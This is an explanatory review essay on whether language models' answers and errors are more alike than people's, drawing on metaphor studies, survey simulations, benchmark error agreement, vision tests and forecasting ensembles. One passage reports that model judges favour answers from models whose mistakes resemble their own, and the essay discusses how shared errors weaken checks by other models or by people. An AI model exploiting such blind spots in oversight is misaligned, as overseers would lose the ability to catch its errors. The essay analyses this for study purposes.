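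In one example, Jiang and colleagues reported that the 1,250 metaphors about time formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". The University of Washington's computer science school, the Allen School (2026), reports that the paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tested the example again. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 mostly newer models and had an AI model label what each one compared time to. They also labelled 2,150 answers from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them.

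The claim of two clusters was wrong for both sets of answers. A river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the older ones, while weaving appeared in only 13.6% and 3.3%. The rest used rarer comparisons, such as a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. The models still showed little variety, though. Among the 617 new answers that offered only one metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, slightly below the 2 that two equally large clusters would have given. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it exaggerates how alike the models' answers usually are.

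Their second objection concerns the similarity threshold of 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had compared it with pairs of answers to different prompts, which typically score about 0.1. Almost any two answers to the same prompt would look alike by that standard. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The typical similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8.

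An average can therefore hide a lot of variety. If two answers with the same idea typically score 0.85 and two with different ideas score 0.70, an average of 0.80 would mean that a third of the pairs expressed different ideas. But this objection accounts for only part of the effect. Even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8, about two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas.

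Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar answers to each prompt came from an average of about eight models. This number is hard to interpret. It would be 1 if each model had its own distinct way of answering, and about 22 if the answers gave no indication of which model wrote them.

Neither team has a usable human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that usually makes this comparison may be making it as often as people do, or more often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts online, but suspected that AI had written most of them and discarded the results.

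They also tested whether users could get more varied answers just by changing the prompt. In one version they told the model to be a poet known for startling imagery, and in another they told it to avoid whatever most language models would say. All five new prompts spread the answers' embeddings more widely. With the strongest prompts, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, and about twice as many answers could not be classified. Better prompts seem to make a model repeat its most common idea less often, but the evidence that they produce more ideas is weak.

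### People and simulated people on the same task

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked 644 people to write metaphors for four experiences, such as sitting through the most boring class they had ever had. About half were native English speakers, and the rest had 34 other native languages among them. Some wrote without AI, some received ideas from an AI model, and some used AI only to help explain a metaphor of their own. To prevent cheating in the group without AI, the software ended a session if the writer switched to another window twice.

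The researchers then gave language models the same four tasks. For each writer, they made a persona from details such as age, education, native language and politics. A simulated crowd was therefore a group of copies of one model with different prompts. Dong and Yakura measured diversity by calculating how similar each metaphor's embedding was to the average embedding of the other metaphors in its pool.

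In the published results, the best simulation, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, had 75.3% of the diversity of the people who wrote without AI. This percentage depends on whether diversity is measured by the average similarity to the center or the average similarity between two members. In a large pool, the first is roughly the square root of the second. The table shows the percentage under both measures, calculated from the published similarities.

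| Pool | Similarity to center | Diversity relative to people without AI, from center | Diversity relative to people without AI, between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 0.41 | 100% | 100% |
| People given AI ideas | 0.46 | 93% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 75% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, some answers written in other languages | 0.53 | 81% | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.70 | 52% | 62% |
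| GPT-4o mini, some answers written in other languages | 0.61 | 67% | 76% |

Raising the temperature made the simulated pools even more varied. Their similarity to the center fell to about 0.50, which corresponds to roughly 85% of human diversity on the researchers' measure. Only GPT-4o mini at the highest temperature was more diverse than that, and about one word in seven was then gibberish. The 75.3% figure therefore describes the best model in its standard setup. The models could get closer to human diversity, but with less fluent text.

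This is a strong design, because the people and the models had the same instructions and tasks. But the researchers did not preregister the simulations, and the human evaluators rated only the metaphors that people had submitted, so nobody compared the quality of human and simulated metaphors. Each task also asked about the writer's own memories, such as a particular class, which a persona built from demographic details has to invent. Some of the human advantage may come from these memories rather than from different ways of thinking, and copies with different documents in their contexts might have some of that advantage too.

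The differences between groups of people were much smaller than the gap between people and models. Without AI, the average similarity was 0.421 for native English speakers and 0.398 for everyone else.

### Thirteen languages and three people per prompt

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models with human volunteers on 390 prompts in 13 languages. The human answers came from an existing collection of conversations, with about three answers to each prompt from different people.

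| Two answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From two different models | 0.750 |
| From two different people | 0.657 |

On these figures, switching from copies of one model to different models removes a little over half of the gap between copies and people. Comparing a group of copies with a group of people is right for this question, but the result doesn't show that a model repeats itself more than a person would, because nobody asked the volunteers to answer the same prompt again.

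The models' answers were also about four times as long as the human ones. Davey and colleagues checked whether this mattered by cutting every answer to 500 characters. With a second embedding model, the gap between copies and people fell only slightly, from 0.143 to 0.134. A measure based only on shared strings of letters also showed a gap. They didn't run these checks on the comparison between different models, so that result is less certain.

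Basque was an exception, because two people's answers were more alike than two models' answers. Some of the smallest models wrote incoherent text in Basque, which makes their answers look varied, so here again a low similarity score can come from bad answers. Across the other languages too, models that translated better into a language tended to write less varied answers in it.

### Captions for photographs

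In *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report an even larger gap. They compared three models' descriptions of 1,000 British and Irish photographs with human-written texts from Geograph, a public archive of such photographs. The average distance from the center of the pool was 0.734 for the human texts and 0.391 to 0.418 for the models' texts.

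This comparison deserves much less weight. The models all followed the same instructions, while Geograph's contributors wrote for an archive and could choose what to say, so one might describe the weather and another the history of a church. Each text in a pool also describes a different picture, so the measure doesn't show how much people or models would differ when describing the same picture.

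### One-word answers from 105 models

Parikh's census of 105 models counts exact one-word answers, so it doesn't rely on embeddings. In 28 of its 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the models' answers. For a tree, 95% of the answers were "oak", and for a tool, 95% were "hammer". Asked to pick any word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. The models came from more than twenty developers, so using models from several developers doesn't guarantee varied answers.

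Parikh compared the models with American students in 20 categories for which the students had listed examples around 2004, using the first example each student gave. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students', and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. When he counted only each model's favorite answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

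The procedures differed slightly, since the students knew they would list several examples and the models gave only one. The students were also a narrow group, so a wider sample of people would probably have varied more. The students' answers varied less than the models' when naming a country, because 66% of the students named their own.

Models that avoid the most common answer often agree on the second most common. When models named a condiment other than "ketchup", 91% of their answers were "mustard". Models also tend to give the same answers when asked for unusual ones. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 fruits instead of the usual four, but 44% of the answers were "durian" and 34% were "rambutan".

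### Models that pose as survey respondents

Opinion surveys offer much larger sets of human answers. Researchers simulate respondents by giving a model a persona, asking it the survey's questions, and repeating this for many personas. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces the idea of "silicon samples" to Argyle and colleagues, who reproduced broad patterns in American political surveys in 2023. Bisbee and colleagues soon showed that simulated respondents can misrepresent how much opinions vary.

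In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) compared the spread of simulated and human answers in four datasets. For each question, they divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the human answers. Squaring this ratio gives the share of the human variance that the simulation reproduced.

| Data | Standard deviation relative to people | Variance relative to people |
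|---|---|---|
| 18 recent studies of American participants | 63% | 40% |
| A survey of about 2,000 people | 58% | 34% |
| 210 social science experiments | 49% | 24% |
| A 2016 American election survey | 99% | 98% |

The first three simulations lost most of the human variance. The last almost matched it, but that result rests on only four questions.

A simulation can match the spread of human answers and still be wrong about which person gives which answer. Ahn and colleagues tested how well a model predicted each person's difference from the average human answer to each question. The predictions explained only 2% to 11% of these differences. In all four datasets, guessing the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using the model's predictions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1 on the first dataset.

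Most of the variation the models missed reflected lasting differences between people. In the survey of about 2,000 people, participants answered some questions again about four weeks later, and 61% of the variance in their differences from the average persisted. Most of this persistent variance was specific to particular questions. For example, someone might like jazz more than most people do and cilantro less, without being more enthusiastic in general. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific variation, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

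Fine-tuning (further training) on human answers can widen the spread of a model's answers without making it better at predicting how individual people differ. In the first set of data, it raised the standard deviation from 63% to 93% of the human figure. But the share of the variance that correctly predicted people's question-specific differences fell from 4.3% to 1.7%, so the simulated people resembled the real ones less.

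Other recent simulations also reproduce human averages better than human variation. *Beyond Averages* (2026) used models to repeat an experiment in which Koreans bought instant noodles under 12 promotions. The models reproduced which promotions people preferred, but not how much the quantities they bought varied or how often they bought unusually large amounts.

Simulated people can also be too consistent from one question to the next. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that Shi and Haupt found this in simulated philosophers, and that further training only partly corrected it. If every persona labelled "conservative" gives the conservative answer to every question, a crowd of 1,000 may contain only a few distinct sets of opinions. The paper also describes work by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė in which a statistical method with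 no language model did as well as the best simulated respondents. Agents that draw on long interviews with real people are more faithful, but much of their variety then comes from the people interviewed.

### Variety without different errors

Apart from the captions, these comparisons give fairly consistent evidence that people's open-ended answers vary more than those of copies of one model, and probably more than those of a mix of models. But tasks like naming a tree or writing a metaphor for a boring class have no single correct answer, so the comparisons can't show whether people have more error-correcting diversity.

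In the experiments on copies described earlier, assigning personas made the copies' reasoning look more varied but hardly improved accuracy. Raising the temperature spread their estimates more widely without making the average much more accurate.

Some of the variation in human answers is also noise. In the survey that asked people the same questions twice, about 39% of the variance in their differences from the average did not persist. Any advantage human groups have over copies of one AI has to come from lasting differences that push people's errors in different directions, and a survey of opinions doesn't measure those.

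## Whether models share errors more than people do

Multiple-choice tests have right answers, so they can show whether different models make the same mistakes. The largest such comparisons include no human test-takers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used two public leaderboards to count how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
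|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Almost every pair of models agreed more often than they would by chance, and models from the same company agreed slightly more than others. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so a customer would have gained almost nothing by using one to check the other. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

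More accurate models agreed more, but how much more depended on the leaderboard. According to the researchers' regression, an average pair of models from different companies agrees on about 60% of shared failures on Helm. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agree on about 74%. On HuggingFace, the same increase in accuracy raises agreement only from about 40% to 45%.

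Agreeing on wrong answers more often than chance is a low standard, because test-writers include wrong options that look right, and people choose those too. At least nine in ten of the people who failed the bat-and-ball problem said 10 cents, so two of them picked at random would agree at least 81% of the time. Most exam questions are less misleading than that one, which is famous for its tempting answer. Still, high agreement on wrong answers doesn't by itself distinguish models from people. This is also true of the finding in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

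### Correcting for accuracy

Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Error consistency corrects for this. If two unrelated models are each right 90% of the time, they will be both right or both wrong on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of the questions. Error consistency, written κ, is the agreement beyond that level as a share of the most that is possible:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

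A κ of 0 means the models fail together as often as chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions. κ is 1 even if their wrong answers to those questions differ, although a vote could easily correct such mistakes.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) changed the measure so that different wrong answers count as disagreement. They also used the probabilities that models assign to each option. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top answers differ even though their probabilities are nearly the same.

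In one study, researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On both tests, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

Shared mistakes matter when one model marks another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. The Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Llama model, although the small model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% versus 51%). All nine judges were more generous to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy.

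### Whether bad questions explain the trend

Critics could reply that the best models agree on "wrong" answers because they already answer every fair question correctly. The questions they still miss would then be ambiguous, or the answer key would be wrong and the models' answers correct.

A few errors in a test's answer key can make models appear to share many more errors than they do. Suppose each question has four options and the key is wrong for 3% of the questions. Two unrelated models know the true answer to some share of the questions and pick one of the three false answers at random on the rest. If each knows half of the answers, they will agree on 34% of the questions where both are marked wrong, close to the 33% expected by chance. If each knows 90%, they will agree on 73%, because most of their shared failures are now mistakes in the key. Agreement rises steeply with accuracy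 even though the models share real errors only by chance.

Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty doesn't explain the trend. This only partly answers the objection, because easy questions can also have wrong answer keys.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) offers a better test. All 37 models in the study were marked wrong on 160 of the more than 12,000 questions in the MMLU-Pro test. If the answer key was wrong on these questions and the true answers were clear, the models should have agreed on the true answers. Instead, the share of models that chose the most popular answer varied by question, spread roughly evenly between 23% and 100%. That spread implies that the models were nearly unanimous on only about one in eight of the 160 questions.

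Wrong answer keys therefore don't seem to explain most of these universal failures. But some of the 37 models were probably too weak to find the true answer, which would hide a wrong key, and the objection applies most to the strongest models. Experts could resolve this by rechecking the questions where the best models agree with each other but not with the key. Until then, the evidence that different models share many mistakes is stronger than the evidence that they share more as they improve.

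### What the outcome adds to a forecast error

Forecasts avoid the problem of wrong answer keys, because events either happen or don't. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 events and reported an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The human range is probably too low for many tasks, as explained earlier. The models' figure is inflated because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models.

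In the earlier example, two forecasters who knew nothing made unrelated guesses, and their errors had a correlation of 0.86. The models knew something, so a closer comparison would be the error correlation between forecasters who also know something but share no bias.

Let v be the variance of the outcomes, and s₁ and s₂ the variances of two people's forecasts. Assume both are calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. The covariance between each person's forecasts and the outcomes is then equal to the variance of the forecasts. If the outcome is the only thing linking the two sets of forecasts, the covariance between them is s₁s₂/v. The covariance between their errors is therefore:

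s₁s₂/v − s₁ − s₂ + v = (v − s₁)(v − s₂)/v

For a calibrated forecaster, v − s is the average squared error, known as the Brier score. Calling the two scores B₁ and B₂, the error correlation is:

r = √(B₁B₂) / v

The three models had Brier scores of 0.161, 0.182 and 0.183. If half of the events happened, v is 0.25, and the formula gives an average correlation of 0.70. Three forecasters as accurate as these models would therefore have an average correlation close to the 0.77 that Spiro measured, even if they shared no method or bias.

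The formula is only a rough guide, because the models were miscalibrated, overestimating the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points. On the 414 questions left after Spiro removed those whose answers had probably leaked into the training data, the formula gives 0.93, compared with a measured value of 0.78. Both results suggest that the outcome alone can produce correlations this high.

The formula also gives more accurate forecasters a lower error correlation, even if they think just as similarly. The combined forecast of the people on Metaculus, the website that supplied the questions, had a Brier score of 0.084. Two calibrated forecasters that accurate would have an error correlation of only 0.34. A fairer test would calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't, which removes the outcome from the comparison. The two ignorant forecasters would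 then have a correlation of 0.

The résumé test in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* has the same weakness. Twenty models rated how well applicants fitted various jobs, and the researchers defined a model's error as its rating minus a human's, so any mistake by the human appears in every model's error. If the human's mistakes had twice the variance of each model's, the measured errors of two models would have a correlation of 0.67 even if the models' own mistakes were unrelated. The average correlation in the study was about 0.65.

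### People and models with the same questions

The best evidence comes from experiments that give people and models the same questions and score them with the same statistic. Most of them concern vision. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) tested ten people and image-recognition networks on the same images, in which shape and texture conflict. One example is a cat with the skin of an elephant. The people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 categories.

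Error consistency (κ) averaged 0.33 between two people and was 0.71 between two of the networks, CORnet-S and ResNet-50. If judges are equally accurate, κ equals the correlation between their successes, so ten such people would be equivalent to about 2.5 independent judges and ten such networks to about 1.4. That pair of networks was unusually alike, but in all three experiments with altered images, the networks were on average more consistent with each other than people were, even when their designs were very different.

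The result supports the claim that machines share more errors than people do, with two reservations. All the networks learned from the same collection of photographs, which may explain some of their shared errors. And some of the difference between people may be noise, such as a blink at the wrong moment, which doesn't help anyone find a shared mistake. Testing each person twice on the same images would show how much.

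These networks are also much older than current models. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 newer systems on 80 black silhouettes that ten people had also tried to recognize. Error consistency between two people averaged 0.49, but ranged from 0.15 to 0.81 across pairs. Thirty-four of the systems were more accurate than the people. Most of those 34 had a different pattern of mistakes from people, but four matched people as well as people matched each other. The strongest scored between 0.54 and 0.59 against the whole human panel.

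These figures compare models with people, but they allow a rough inference about how models compare with each other. Claude Opus 4.6's successes correlated at 0.81 with the share of people who recognized each silhouette. If a second model's successes followed that share just as closely, the two models' successes would correlate at about 0.81², or 0.66, even if nothing else connected them. The correlation between two people is lower, at 0.49. Models can therefore make human-like mistakes and still be more alike than people are, because they vary less from the common human pattern.

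Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reached a different conclusion using blurred, noisy and otherwise distorted photographs. None of the models they tested came close to the error consistency between people. The disagreement may come from the images or the choice of models, since the closest matches to people in Athreya and Malladi's test were all commercial systems with private weights.

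Their research also shows that the overlap between people's errors varies greatly with difficulty, so no single figure can describe it. Under some moderate distortions, people became less accurate but failed more consistently on the same images. When the distortion was so strong that people were guessing, their errors became nearly unrelated. In some low-contrast conditions, people failed on the same images but often gave different wrong answers, so the right answer could still win a vote.

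One comparison in the table comes from outside vision. It uses the anti-missile program that students and, later, AI systems wrote from the same specification. A dash means there is no figure to compare.

| Task and source | Statistic | People with people | Models with models | People with models | Measured alike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting shape and texture, Geirhos and colleagues | Error consistency | 0.33 | 0.71 (one pair) | 0.07 | Yes |
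| Silhouettes, Athreya and Malladi | Error consistency | 0.49 | — | Up to 0.59 | Yes |
| Anti-missile program, Knight and Leveson, Ron and colleagues | Failures removed by voting among three versions | 95% | 66% | — | Nearly |
| Yes-or-no forecasts, Spiro | Error correlation | 0.1–0.3 | 0.77 | — | No |
| Helm, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* | Agreement when both are wrong | — | 60% | — | No human group |
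| Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | Agreement when both are wrong | — | 87% | — | No human group |

Only two rows have comparable figures for people and models. In both, models shared more of their errors than people did, but one row covers old image networks, and the result in the other depends heavily on a single geometric mistake. No row has comparable figures for the kind of question people usually ask a chatbot.

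### Adding people to a group of models

Even if models share many errors with each other, a person might make different ones. Suppose a single judgement has an expected squared error of 100, whether it comes from a person or a model. Let the error correlation be 0.4 between two people, 0.8 between two models and 0.3 between a person and a model. Averaging two judgements then gives an expected squared error of 70 for two people, 90 for two models and 65 for a person and a model.

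The mixed pair does best here because a person's errors resemble a model's less than they resemble another person's. If the correlation between a person's errors and a model's were 0.5, the mixed pair's error would be 75, and two people would do better.

The old image networks easily met this condition, because their error consistency with people was only about 0.07, compared with 0.33 between people. The most human-like systems in Athreya and Malladi's silhouette test did not meet it, because they matched the human panel at least as closely as a typical person did. Models that err more like people may be easier to understand, but people are also less useful for catching those models' mistakes.

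Spiro looked for a similar overlap in forecasting. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, people were too optimistic or too pessimistic about much the same topics as the models later were, with a correlation of 0.87. If that is right, human forecasters would often miss the models' mistakes. However, the correlation is very uncertain, because it is based on only five topics and was −0.28 for questions resolved after the release.

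*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on errors that doctors and language models share, cites research by Zöller and colleagues titled *Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. The title's claim fits the arithmetic of mixed pairs if doctors and models often fail on different cases.

In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists made a diagnosis and then saw an AI system's suggestions. Each specialist corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong initial diagnoses. They sometimes switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong suggestion, but all of them improved overall.

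The system therefore caught some errors that a doctor had made. It may have erred on different cases, or it may just have been more accurate. The specialists also kept a wrong diagnosis more often than they corrected it. Since they had the final say, the experiment tested how well a model can correct people. It didn't test the reverse, which the argument for human institutions depends on.

### Combining models from different developers

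Combining different models can give worse results than using the best one alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

The paper overstates the last figure by calling it a sign that the group "knows" the answer. On a question with four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time. The comparison with the best model is also a little unfair to voting, because the researchers could identify the best model only after marking the answers. But an organization that had tested the models on similar questions could make much the same choice.

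Accuracy can matter more than variety in other settings too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulated a job market in which firms used models to rank applicants. Firms hired the best applicants when each used one of the newest models, even though those models agreed with each other more than randomly chosen ones did. Hiring outcomes were worst when every firm used the same randomly chosen model.

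Early forecasting results were encouraging. Douven describes a 2024 experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. But the comparison used only 31 questions, so it could have missed a fairly large difference.

Douven's own results are less encouraging. He asked 15 models for probabilities on questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. On 94 questions resolved after all the models' training data ended, the plain average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, which is worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50% (lower is better).

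He then trained a simple statistical method on older questions to give each model its own weight, which improved the score to 0.241. The method tended to give larger weights to models whose errors were less correlated with the others', and a model's accuracy had little effect on its weight. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so a high forecast from one of them lowered the group's forecast.

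Douven concludes that the benefit came from models with complementary errors, but the evidence is mixed. Forecasting 50% every time would have achieved almost nine-tenths of the improvement over the plain average, so much of the gain may have come from more cautious forecasts. A formula that used only the difference between two models' forecasts scored 0.243, and it can only give probabilities from 27% to 73%. The link between a model's weight and its independence is based on only 15 models and could be due to chance.

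Caution can't explain the whole gain, though, because moving every forecast closer to 50% would not change their order, and the weighted combination also ordered events better. Across random pairs of one event that happened and one that didn't, the plain average gave the higher probability to the one that happened 49.8% of the time, no better than a coin toss. The weighted combination did so 63.3% of the time, so the differences between the models must have contained some real information.

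People still did much better. In August 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models, the market's prices had about half the squared error of the models' average. The comparison covered 208 questions, and the models might have seen some of the outcomes in training, which should have helped them. But the traders could read the news and respond to each other's bets, while the models could not search the internet. The market's lead may therefore come more from information and incentives than from differences in how people think.

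Aitchison and colleagues at the company Mantic gave five models research material, tested them on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament, and looked for the best combination of five forecasts. The best combination had two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. On a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100, the best combination without Grok 4 scored about 1.7 points less. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points, because other models could replace them.

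Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model alone, so it seems to have helped the team by making different predictions, as the identity for squared errors would lead us to expect. But the search allowed at most three forecasts from any one model, so it could not have chosen five copies of the best one. A separate test without this limit also favored mixtures. Combining GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained at most about 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding the specially trained model gained about 2.7.

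Aitchison and colleagues also used the same 113 questions to choose the best team and to measure its score. With 101 possible teams, part of the winner's lead is probably luck, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Testing the teams on new questions would show whether Grok 4 is still worth including.
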